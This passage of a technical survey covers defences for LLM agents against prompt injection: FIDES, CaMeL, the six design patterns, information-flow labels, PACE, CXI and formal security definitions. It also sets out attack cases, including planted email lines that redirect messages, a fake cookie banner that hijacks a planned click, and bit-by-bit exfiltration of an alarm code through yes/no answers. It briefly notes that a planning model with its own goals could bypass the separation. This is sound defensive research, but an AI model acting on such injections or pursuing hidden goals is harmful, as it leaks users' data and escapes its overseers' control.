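FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the planning model choose whether to open a variable and read it. If it does, the policies restrict what it may do afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the agent can ask the user to vouch for the text in a variable before opening it. With a ten-item list, one question can replace ten requests to approve separate actions, but the user then has to spot a planted item among the ten.

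### Restricting the quarantined model's answer

Some data-dependent tasks need only a small piece of information from the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check her top three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. No single sequence of calls works for every mailbox, but the planning model only needs to know whether there is a request.

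FIDES can handle this by sending the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the emails. Constrained decoding limits the quarantined model's output to those two answers, and the planning model then reads the result. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a fixed set of fields. The planning model then passes those fields to the calendar tool as a variable, without reading them.

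A planted line can still change a no to a yes or put the wrong people in the event, but it cannot get a sentence to the planning model, so it cannot trigger any action other than creating a calendar event. Willison's original proposal already allowed the planning model to read a category from a fixed list, as long as ordinary software first checked that the output was on the list.

Such a list might let the quarantined model choose to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email. This partly solves the to-do problem, since the assistant can do any item that matches a job on the list. But an attacker can also pick any job on the list, so the designer should include only jobs that a stranger can safely trigger. Forwarding mail probably isn't safe unless something else fixes the recipient.

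A fixed format does not always restrict an answer much. A field that accepts only email addresses keeps out a paragraph of instructions but still accepts the attacker's address. Designers therefore need to consider an answer's possible effects as well as its format, and FIDES records the type of each answer in its label for this purpose.

### Six patterns for restricting an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six designs, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that agents built for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees while they run on the current kind of language model. Each design therefore gives up some tasks in exchange for protection.

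The action-selector pattern gives up the most capability. The model picks from a set of actions the developers wrote in advance, and it never sees the results. A customer-service assistant might fetch a link to a customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads the order, text planted there cannot influence it, but the assistant also cannot answer questions about the order's contents. Nor can it do anything the developers did not foresee.

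In plan-then-execute, the model finishes its list of calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user wants today's schedule sent to her boss, the model commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can change the body of that email but not its destination. The pattern rules out tasks where the choice of calls depends on what the model reads, such as the to-do list.

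Fixing the tools in advance gives less protection if their arguments can still change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that is limited in advance to a search command and a move command. Planted text might still cause the model to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, even though both commands seem harmless. Passing variables by name helps because the planning model then writes the search terms and the destination before any file can influence them.

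In the map-reduce pattern, the orchestrator gives each document to a separate quarantined model and combines the answers. To collect this month's invoices for the accounts department, it asks each model whether its file is an invoice and accepts only yes or no. Instructions in a malicious file can get that file included, but they cannot change the answer for any other file, and the attacker could have achieved the same result by sending a fake invoice. The pattern does not suit tasks that require comparing documents, such as finding two invoices that contradict each other.

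The Dual LLM pattern is more flexible because the planning model can send any variable to the quarantined model at any point in the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness under this pattern, because such an assistant should not be taking new instructions from mail anyway. That is reasonable for summaries and replies, but a user could not forward herself a to-do list for the assistant to carry out. The code-then-execute pattern extends the idea by having the planning model write a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined models.

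Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's request, which the other patterns mostly do not address. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The orchestrator then deletes the request from the context, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. The reply cannot address anything the query left out, such as a question about how two cars differ.

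### CaMeL: the plan as a program

A fixed list of calls is awkward for a request such as "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week." The assistant does not know how many messages it will send until it has searched the mailbox. A program can handle this with a loop.

In CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, the planning model writes its whole plan as a program before it sees any untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the program uses a restricted form of Python, without features such as open-ended "while" loops. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program calls the quarantined model like any other function. Here is a short plan, adapted from one of theirs:

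```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = quarantined("Find Bob's address", messages, EmailAddress)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Suppose an attacker posts their own address in the channel as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns that address, and the program sends the message to the attacker, even though every call in the plan runs as written. Hiding the text protects the choice of calls but not their arguments. In the mail example, the planted line could not change the recipient only because the recipient came from the user's request. Similarly, if the program for the vacation notice identifies regular collaborators by how often they write, a stranger can qualify by writing often.

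CaMeL tries to close this gap by tagging every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their tags. A policy could block anything from being sent to an address taken from a channel where strangers can post. Willison has since added a note to his 2023 post saying that CaMeL addresses a potential flaw in his proposal.

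A program can also contain branches. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data may affect which branch of a CaMeL plan runs but cannot add a branch. CaMeL can therefore handle the meeting request with an "if" statement, even though the task is data dependent by Costa and colleagues' definition. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the steps. The to-do list fits both definitions, and no plan written in advance can cover every item someone might put on it.

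CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in when they plan. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole plan at the start, so the orchestrator can examine it before making any call. FIDES's planning model chooses one call at a time, so it can respond to a restricted answer it has just read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises both systems for building the split between the two models into their architecture, which makes other arrangements hard to use.

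Planning everything in advance is hardest when the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. An ordinary computer-use agent takes a screenshot after each click before deciding what to do next. A planning model that isn't allowed to see the screen has to plan for possibilities such as a browser that is already open, a cookie banner that covers the page, or a click that does nothing. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a branch for each possibility. At each branching point, the quarantined model describes the screen, a second query compares the description with the expected screen, and the interpreter picks a branch.

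Plans for computer use are long, averaging 213 lines and about 40 branches. CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo, where tools have clear names and return structured data. Roughly half of the steps in the computer-use plans were only fallbacks that a given run never used. The approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, so for now it is more a demonstration than a replacement for ordinary agents.

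### What can still go wrong

The quarantined model can write a false summary. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs it to produce an empty one. A policy could prevent this by requiring the body of every outgoing message to come from trusted data, but that would also stop the assistant from sending accurate summaries of outside mail, which is what the user wanted.

Private data can leak even when the attacker adds no recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender requests. If the sender is the attacker, the plan already includes a message to him. The quarantined model needs his email and the user's private mail to draft the reply, and a line planted in his email can make it include more than the user intended, perhaps encoded in invisible characters. Dongol notes more generally that a corrupted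 answer can contain anything that the query passed to the quarantined model. Designers can limit the leak by putting less private data into each query.

Displaying the answer can also leak data. Willison describes an image whose web address contains the stolen text, which reaches the attacker's server when the user's software loads the image. He recommends allowing links and images only from approved sites. An attacker may also try to trick the user into sending the data herself, for instance by telling her to paste scrambled text into a website to get a funny picture.

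A spoiled message comes from the user's own account, so the colleague who receives it may trust a request to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. If the colleague has an assistant, the message may also carry a prompt injection to that assistant. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an injection can spread in the same way within a system whose agents all use CaMeL. One agent included a summary containing planted text in its request to another agent, whose planning model treated that text as part of its user's instructions.

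An attacker can also steer the program into a branch that the planning model wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Plans for web tasks usually begin by closing any cookie banner, so an attacker can predict this step without seeing the plan. The quarantined model finds the fake banner, the program clicks it exactly as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

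Policies help little here because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning. The same call may close a banner, delete a file or open a malicious page. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking an independent model to confirm the quarantined model's findings. They then designed an attack against each check. The fake banner also appears in the page's code, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels can make the quarantined model return an answer that looks right to the checker.

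The planning model can also make mistakes without an attacker, and hiding data from it may cause some of them. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planning model the transactions' amounts and dates but hid their descriptions, because outsiders can write them. The model treated a transaction as suspicious because its amount was large, and changed the password without opening the description. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Costa and colleagues also saw planning models mix up variable names.

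The separation does not protect against a planning model with goals of its own. That model holds the tools, and it can write the outsider's address into the plan without reading any email. A policy may stop the message when the program tries to send it. But CaMeL checks its policies against one call at a time, and Nikolaou and colleagues point out that some rules cover the whole run, such as requiring that every security incident the agent opens eventually be resolved or passed to a person. If a plan leaves an incident open, the interpreter has no forbidden call to refuse.

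## Labels that record where data came from and who may see it

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a much older technique that tracks data through a program and limits where it can go. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out a mathematical model of the technique that researchers still use. Most systems of the time controlled who could open a file but not what happened to its contents afterwards. In a military system, for example, an officer with the right clearance could copy a secret file into an unclassified one, which anyone could then read.

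Denning gave every file and variable a security class. She wrote A → B if information in class A may move to class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything a program computes from data in both. A program may then store f(a, b) in c only if

class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c).

Most of the rules follow from the need for consistency. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, because a program could move it in two steps. A ⊕ B, the class of a value computed from A and B, must be at least as restrictive as each of them. A system that allowed c = a + b but forbade c = a would not protect a, since a program could set b to 0. But A ⊕ B should not be more restrictive than necessary, so if A and B may each flow to C, their combination may too. If there are finitely many classes, including a lowest one, these rules make them a lattice, an ordered set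 in which any two members have a least upper bound.

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on someone's medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}, and it may go only to places cleared for both.

### Trust labels and reader labels

Costa and colleagues apply this model to agents. Each piece of data carries a label with two parts, one for trust and one for confidentiality. The symbol ⊔, called the join, does the work of Denning's ⊕. If z derives from x and y, then

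label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

The trust part is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and combining the two gives U (T ⊔ U = U). A summary of nine messages from colleagues and one from a stranger is therefore untrusted, because the stranger may have influenced any sentence in it.

The confidentiality part can be as simple as public or secret, in which case secret wins. A more useful version lists the people who may read the data, and the join is the intersection of the lists. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then the readers of anything derived from both are

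{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A may not read the second document, and D may not read the first. If two documents have no reader in common, nobody may read a text that draws on both.

The two parts of a label are independent. A stranger's web page is untrusted and public, while the company payroll is trusted and secret. A private email from a stranger is both untrusted and secret, so it could make an assistant that reads it do something harmful, and the assistant could reveal its contents to someone who shouldn't see them.

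### The labelled loop

FIDES attaches these labels to the messages, tool calls and tool results in the agent loop.

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out trusted and public, unless someone gives them another label.
2. When a model writes something, its output takes the join of the labels of everything in its context.
3. Before each tool call, the orchestrator compares the labels on the call with the policy. It runs the call only if the policy allows it.
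4. The tool's result takes a label at least as restrictive as those of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

Labels matter when the assistant stores data in memory. If it saves a note based on a stranger's email, the note is still untrusted when the assistant reads it a month later.

Every token a model writes can depend on its whole context, so the orchestrator makes the deliberately crude assumption that every token does. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer. The model then answers again from those messages alone, and the new answer takes only their labels. FIDES omits this method for simplicity.

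The crude rule quickly becomes a burden in a monolithic agent, because the agent's single context takes on the most restrictive label of everything the agent has read, and nothing it reads later can relax that label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, lists this as a limitation. Once the text of an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. An assistant that has read one stranger's email could no longer book a dentist's appointment for its user, even if the email is unrelated. A compound system avoids this by giving the email to a quarantined model, which keeps the planning model's context trusted.

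### Two policies

Most of the policies in this work combine two rules. In Kolluri and colleagues' terms, these are "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

Trusted action applies to consequential actions. The model must have chosen the tool in a trusted context, and any arguments that matter for safety must have trusted labels. For an outgoing email, these arguments would include the recipient's address but might not include the body.

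The permitted flow rule applies to data that leaves the system. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of recipients, the rule requires R ⊆ S. A message to three people fails this check if one of them is not in S.

Permitted flow on its own does not stop prompt injection. Suppose a web page contains false news about a company and a line telling the assistant to send the news to all the user's contacts. The page is public, so permitted flow lets the assistant send it to anyone. The rule does guarantee that no such line can make the assistant send the contacts anything they aren't allowed to read.

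The trusted action rule on its own lets the assistant send secrets out, but only if it was working in a trusted context when it decided to send them. Costa and colleagues treat such a release as intentional, and computer scientists call this robust declassification. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data if either rule holds. A more cautious company could require both, so that the assistant could not send a document to anyone outside the document's list of readers, even if the user directly asked it to.

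Microsoft applies both ideas to an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. A stranger files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. The report is labelled untrusted and public. If the model follows the instruction, it can read the password file, but that file is labelled private, so the context becomes private too. The tool that posts comments accepts only public material, so the orchestrator blocks the call. It would also block an attempt to overwrite one of the project's files, because the tool that writes files accepts only trusted input.

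Neither rule requires anyone to recognise the attack. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that designers should assume a model's mistake or an injected line can make an agent do anything a user's prompt can. On that assumption, it makes sense to check what an action would do with labelled data, however innocent the text looks.

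### The mail assistant with labels

In the running example, the user wants the system to send her manager a summary of her recent project mail. Suppose the search finds two messages. One is a progress report that Ana, a colleague, sent to the user and the manager. The company treats mail from colleagues as trusted. The other message, which contains the planted line, was sent by an outsider to the user alone. The orchestrator treats an email's sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it, as Costa and colleagues do in their tests.

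| Step | One model reads everything | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes her request | Context: trusted, public | Planning context: trusted, public |
| The search returns Ana's report (trusted; Ana, user, manager) and the outsider's message (untrusted; outsider, user) | Context: untrusted; user only | Planning context: unchanged. The orchestrator stores the messages as VAR1 and VAR2, each with its own label |
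| A model writes the summary | Summary: untrusted; user only | VAR3: untrusted; user only |
| A model requests the email to the manager | Tool choice, address and body: untrusted; user only | Tool choice and address: trusted, public. Body: untrusted; user only |
| Check for trusted action | Fails | Passes if the policy accepts an untrusted body |
| Check for permitted flow | Fails | Fails, because the manager did not receive the outsider's message |

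When one model reads everything, the orchestrator also blocks the attack. If the model tries to forward the top message in the mailbox to the outsider, it makes that choice in an untrusted context, and the outsider isn't on the list of readers. But the orchestrator blocks the legitimate summary as well, because both calls carry the same labels.

FIDES lets the honest summary go to the manager if the company requires outgoing mail to satisfy either rule, but blocks it if the company requires both. The address line is the orchestrator's only evidence of who may read the stranger's email, so the summary is blocked even though the user probably doesn't mind her manager seeing that email.

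A better plan would avoid the problem. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. If the orchestrator treats those addresses as trusted and public, the planning model can use them to identify the message that came from outside and request a summary of Ana's report alone. That summary would be trusted, and Ana, the user and the manager would be allowed to read it, so sending it would pass both checks.

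FIDES hides a value from the planning model only when reading it would change the context's label, as the table also shows. The dual-model design in the previous section hid every tool result. When a tool returns a result in FIDES, the orchestrator compares each field's label with the context's. If the field's label is no more restrictive, the planning model sees the value. Otherwise the orchestrator stores the value in a variable with its own label and shows the model only the variable's name.

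A public holiday calendar from a trusted source therefore stays visible, and so does a second untrusted web page once the context is untrusted. The context ends up with the same label as if the orchestrator had hidden everything, but the planning model can read more of the data. If the planning model opens a variable, the context takes on that variable's label. Kolluri and colleagues' agent then opens all the others too, because it uses variables only to hide untrusted text and gains nothing by keeping the rest closed.

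In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a simpler version in which the orchestrator hid values based only on trust and left confidentiality to the policies. This orchestrator would have shown Ana's report to the planning model.

### How much an answer can carry

The answer types that FIDES records in its labels form their own lattice, ordered by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then allow a calendar event to be created based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not on an untrusted paragraph.

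An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no and about 1.6 bits for a choice among three jobs. Even one bit can cause harm if the system uses it to decide whether to pay an invoice.

Several small answers can also together identify a larger value. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any of the million six-digit codes, because they can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. Nineteen are too few, since they can distinguish only 524,288.

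Suppose the user's mailbox contains the code for her office alarm. Her assistant has the quarantined model check the mailbox for meeting requests, and invites the sender whenever the model answers yes. An attacker sends an email telling the model to answer yes only if the first binary digit of the alarm code is 1. The attacker learns that digit from whether an invitation arrives. After twenty such emails, one for each binary digit, the attacker has the whole code, although no invitation contained it.

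The type label does not catch this, because the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label. The orchestrator could count the bits it has released and stop at a limit. After ten bits, about a thousand codes would still be possible. The count would have to carry over between runs, because the attacker can spread the emails over several weeks. A simpler precaution is to show the quarantined model only the email it is checking, so it never sees the code.

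The attack works because a choice can reveal data without copying it. Denning called this an implicit flow. Her example is a program that sets b to 0 if a is 0. If b started at some other value, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers direct flows of data but not implicit ones.

Costa and colleagues also left constrained answers out of the version they tested on AgentDojo, because most of the tasks did not need them. The benchmark results are therefore not evidence for or against capacity labels.

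### Deliberate exceptions

Labels only become more restrictive as data is combined. Without exceptions, a system that kept reusing its own results would accumulate a lot of untrusted data that hardly anyone could read. Information-flow control therefore allows two kinds of exception. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, as when a user reviews a to-do list from an email and confirms that the assistant should carry it out. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label, as when a company approves a press release based on confidential notes.

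These exceptions can undo the protection if the wrong party controls them. An assistant that endorsed any email containing the words "approved by the user" would trust any attacker who typed them. The decision to endorse must come from a person or from code that untrusted text cannot influence. Accepting an untrusted yes-or-no answer is also an endorsement, which whoever wrote the policy made in advance.

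Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse data but not declassify it, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation. An employee might want her assistant to tell the personnel department about her medical leave but not her manager. If she declassified the information once, the assistant could send it to either. Kolluri and colleagues think it safer to ask her about each message.

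Software can also make exceptions automatically. Costa and colleagues mention a system that relabels a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has scanned it. This would let the agent do more, but if an attacker fooled the detector, the system would label the attacker's text as trusted and every later check would accept it. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on detectors this way can weaken the guarantee.

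### Tracking the origin of each argument

FIDES already gives each argument of a tool call its own label, but an argument that the model writes out itself takes the label of the whole context. If the planning model opens one untrusted email and then writes the manager's address, the address is labeled untrusted, even though the user supplied it in her request. Several systems from 2026 try to avoid this by tracking where each argument came from.

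*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives every argument in a tool call a role and a minimum level of trust. Its PACT system has six roles, including "target" for recipients and web addresses, "command" for anything a computer will execute, and "content" for ordinary text. An email's recipient can therefore require more trust than its body. If nobody has described a tool's arguments, PACT treats the whole call as one unit, which is safe but more restrictive.

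*PACE: Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further. This system is unrelated to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of the same name. Before each call, PACE freezes the arguments and compares them with values it has already seen. A match links the argument to that value's history. PACE then runs two checks.

The path check builds a graph of how data has moved and looks for a route from a secret or untrusted source to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it breaks the route by cutting the set of links with the lowest total weight, which often means blocking the new call. It can cut only the new call's links because earlier calls have already run.

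The effect check compares the call's effects with the user's request. PACE turns this request into a list of permissions that cover the operation, the resources and the budget, among other things. Nothing a model writes can extend this list.

On eight benchmarks with three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. On AgentDojo with the GPT model, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 8.1% of the time with PACE. Utility fell by less than three points on the full benchmarks. A search for new attacks tailored to the defence succeeded on none of 30 targets, while 21 succeeded against the undefended agent. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

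Li and colleagues got these results with a looser version of PACE that lacks the full guarantee. In this version, the effect check can restore a call that the path check has blocked. The restored call still matches the user's permissions, but the system no longer guarantees that the dangerous route is closed.

An experiment that switched the components on and off suggests why they needed the looser version. On a sample of AgentDojo cases with the Qwen model, the path check, which traces the origin of an action's arguments, stopped every attack on its own but cut the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check, which compares the action with the user's request, also stopped every attack on its own, and the agent still completed 64.6% of the tasks. Utility fell more on some of the sampled cases than on the full benchmarks. On the sampled AgentDyn cases, it fell from 66.7%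 without a defence to 33.3% with the complete system.

PACE's matching also misses some flows that FIDES's cruder rule catches. PACE detects a secret that has been copied or encoded in a standard way, but not one that a model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. Summaries are paraphrases, and they are the mail assistant's most ordinary output, so the path check could miss private information in them. FIDES labels a summary according to what the model read before writing it, so the label is the same however the model words the summary.

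Matching can also miss an attacker's influence on which value the model chooses. Suppose a user's request mentions both her manager and her lawyer, and a planted line causes the model to write to the lawyer instead of the manager. The lawyer's address came from the user, even though the attacker caused the model to choose it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from.

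Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, divides the fields of each tool call according to the authority they need. Text that an attacker could have written may go into a plain data field, such as the body of a comment. It may go into a protected field, such as the choice of tool, the recipient or the approval status, only after trusted code has checked it and released it for that field alone. For example, if the name of a broken file appears in an error log, the code can confirm that the file exists in the project and let the agent use the name as a file path. The agent still cannot use the log to choose which command to run or to mark a change as approved. Santos-Grueiro calls these releases declassification, but this report calls them endorsements because they raise the data's level of trust.

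CXI can control influence by using a separate model call to write each protected field. That call receives only trusted material and values released for the field. Developers who run the model themselves can also block its attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, from reaching the untrusted text. But the model may already have written other tokens influenced by that text, and those can pass the influence on. The strictest version therefore starts each protected field from a fresh context.

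CXI also checks whether a call should happen at all and what its content will do, neither of which argument labels cover. An attacker who cannot change a payment's amount or recipient might still get the agent to make the payment twice, so each call needs its own single-use permission. For a code change, CXI authorises an exact change to the project's files and rejects the call if anything differs when it runs.

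In 720 AgentDojo runs under six test conditions, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions among the 204 that CXI allowed. The 400 runs of a coding benchmark also produced none, and the agent completed the task safely in 231 of them. Of the other runs, 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output and 61 because the proposed change lacked authorisation. In the remaining 35, the change ran but did not solve the task.

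A smaller test compared CXI with simplified versions of other approaches. CXI rejected all 20 attacks, while an approximation of argument tracking rejected 12. Both allowed all six legitimate actions. The cases were built around the failures that CXI's parts address, and the simplified versions are not implementations of PACT, CaMeL or FIDES. The comparison suggests that the extra checks catch different problems, but it doesn't show how common those problems are.

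### Who assigns the labels

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted, who may read each document and which tool arguments are dangerous, because none of these systems judges whether a text is trustworthy from the text alone. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, developers make these decisions in the code for each tool. For example, the tool that fetches bug reports labels every report untrusted and copies the project's public or private setting. The orchestrator handles the labels from then on.

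Labelling existing data often involves guesswork. Costa and colleagues treated the people on an email's address line as its permitted readers, although the sender may have shared it more widely. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company setting up its own assistant doesn't know which fields future attacks will target.

Wrongly labeling data trusted is harder to notice than wrongly labeling it untrusted. If someone labels a colleague's report untrusted, the user notices because the assistant refuses to act on it or asks for approval. There is no such interruption when someone labels a stranger's email trusted. The planted line enters the planning model's context, and the forwarding attack passes the trusted-action check. The error also spreads, because everything the assistant derives from that email looks trusted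 too.

By default, Microsoft's framework currently treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label removes the protection without any warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. CXI is stricter and rejects any call that contains an unclassified field.

A label can be correct and still lead a system to trust the wrong text. If Ana forwards a stranger's message, the mail server can correctly label the email as coming from Ana. An orchestrator that trusts all her mail will then trust the stranger's text. It will also trust messages from anyone who takes over her account.

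The fields of a tool call need as much care as the data. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields. A first review found 18 problems, nine of them serious. The 18 included approvals that relied on ordinary prose and content that counted as plain data but could change how a system behaved. Santos-Grueiro fixed the problems before the final evaluation, but warns that policies written by other people would need their own review.

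## What can be proved about the system

A company can review every label and policy and still not know whether they keep its data safe. Proving that they do requires a definition of "safe". Researchers have applied at least three definitions to agents, and even a simple assistant can be safe under one and unsafe under another.

A run, r, is one execution of an agent. Let Act(r) be the content an outsider supplied in that run, such as the text of an email, and let Obs(r) be what the outsider saw, such as messages they received.

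### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference, which dates from 1982, requires that what the outsider sees does not depend on the user's secrets at all:

for all runs r₁ and r₂, if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), then Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂).

Suppose an assistant looks up the user's account number, reads a stranger's email and shows the user a summary. If the assistant has no tool that could send anything out, it meets the definition, because the stranger sees nothing, regardless of the account number.

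Dongol describes a calendar assistant that violates noninterference when it works as intended. It answers emailed meeting requests with the times when the user is free, so two runs with the same request but different calendars produce different replies. The company could add a policy that permits this release, but it would need one for every task. Such a policy also describes only what the agent may reveal and doesn't describe what an injection adds.

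FIDES would have to be far stricter to guarantee noninterference. Costa and colleagues explain that after running any tool that may read secrets, the orchestrator would have to refuse every tool whose effects an outsider might see. For example, an assistant that had searched the user's private mail could not send a stranger even a fixed message saying "received".

They therefore prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Take one path through the agent's program, meaning a particular sequence of steps, and let g be its combined effect on the stored data, including outgoing messages. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two stores of data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires, for every path that the agent can take from d₁,

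if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

An agent that copies private notes into a message to an outsider fails, because on the same path it would send different text if the notes were different. An agent passes if it sends "1" when the notes mention a merger and "0" when they don't, because on the path where it sends "1", it would send "1" whatever the notes contained. The definition doesn't cover why the agent took that path, even though the outsider can learn from the message whether the notes mention a merger.

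Costa and colleagues accept this gap to keep the system usable, and they argue that explicit secrecy, combined with rules on which actions may run, stops most practical injection attacks. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. The proof for FIDES also assumes that the model is deterministic, although deployed models usually pick tokens partly at random.

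### Relative security

Noninterference and explicit secrecy are both defined for a single agent. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent, which carries out the same plan under the same runtime monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The approach comes from research on processors that run instructions before it is known whether they will be needed, a behavior that the Spectre attacks exploited. In that research, the reference was a processor that ran every instruction in order.

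Write leak(A, s₁, s₂) if agent A has two runs, one with secrets s₁ and one with secrets s₂, in which the outsider supplies the same content but sees different things. An agent is relatively secure if, for all s₁ and s₂,

leak(agent, s₁, s₂) implies leak(reference, s₁, s₂).

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches, but the outsider may send the reference a different email.

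That freedom lets the calendar assistant pass. Suppose an email that is not a meeting request says "send your calendar", and the model sends it. The outsider learns when the user is free, but a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same thing. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it include the code, the assistant fails, because no email could make the reference send the code.

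| Agent | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a stranger's email for the user and cannot send anything | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sends its calendar because of an injection, but would also send it for a genuine request | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Sends a reset code because of an injection | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sends "1" or "0" because an injection tied the choice to private notes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

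Relative security can be too permissive. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess the user's six-digit alarm code and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole code. That one message reveals what could take up to a million guesses to find. The agent still satisfies relative security, because for any two codes, the plan allows a guess that would tell them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference's input may not depend on the secrets, and this agent fails that version.

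A new restriction can also turn a pass into a fail. For example, a plan might send the outsider a secret by design, while an injection puts the same secret into a web address. The agent passes while it has both tools. If the company withdraws the sending tool, the reference reveals nothing, and the web request becomes a leak caused only by the injection. The verdict therefore measures what injections add to the agent's disclosures, not how much it reveals in total.

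### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

Dongol's main theorem applies to agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and a runtime monitor decides on every tool call and every untrusted read. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, what calls those instructions produce, and at which steps the model follows them. A call's arguments may draw on anything in the agent's memory, including secrets.

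The proofs in this section hold even if the model fails to resist attack. They therefore don't rely on defenses like spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. Spotlighting may help with real models, but for any way of marking the text, some possible model would treat the marked text exactly as an unprotected model treats the original. In the worst case, then, the agent still leaks data, so a proof that covers every model can't assume spotlighting works.

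The monitor keeps a set C of the tools that the agent may use. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes a set F of tools from C. This removal is called a fence. By the fence theorem, every plan is relatively secure if F contains every tool an injection could call and nothing later gives those tools back.

Suppose the earlier assistant, which looks up an account number and summarises an email, can also fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address that ends in the account number. If the model follows it, the request delivers the number to whoever runs the site. With a fence, the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email, so the call does nothing.

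The proof compares the agent with its reference step by step. They behave identically until the first untrusted read. After that, the agent may request an injected call, which the monitor refuses. The refusal changes neither the monitor's records nor anything the outsider sees, so the reference can wait. When the agent returns to its plan, both take the same step and get the same decision. The outsider therefore sees the same thing in both cases, and any leak in one also occurs in the other. The argument does not depend on the plan's contents, so a single proof covers all plans and also establishes the uniform version.

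The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's earlier responses, and a real model could do either. It also assumes that the outsider can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the agent runs indefinitely, the model must not keep obeying injections forever, or the plan would never proceed.

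An injection could also act as a small program that overwrites a variable. If the plan later sends that variable, a fence does not prevent the leak, because the call that sends it is part of the plan. Dongol extends the theorem to such programs, provided the system discards their changes afterwards and the fence covers their reads as well as their calls.

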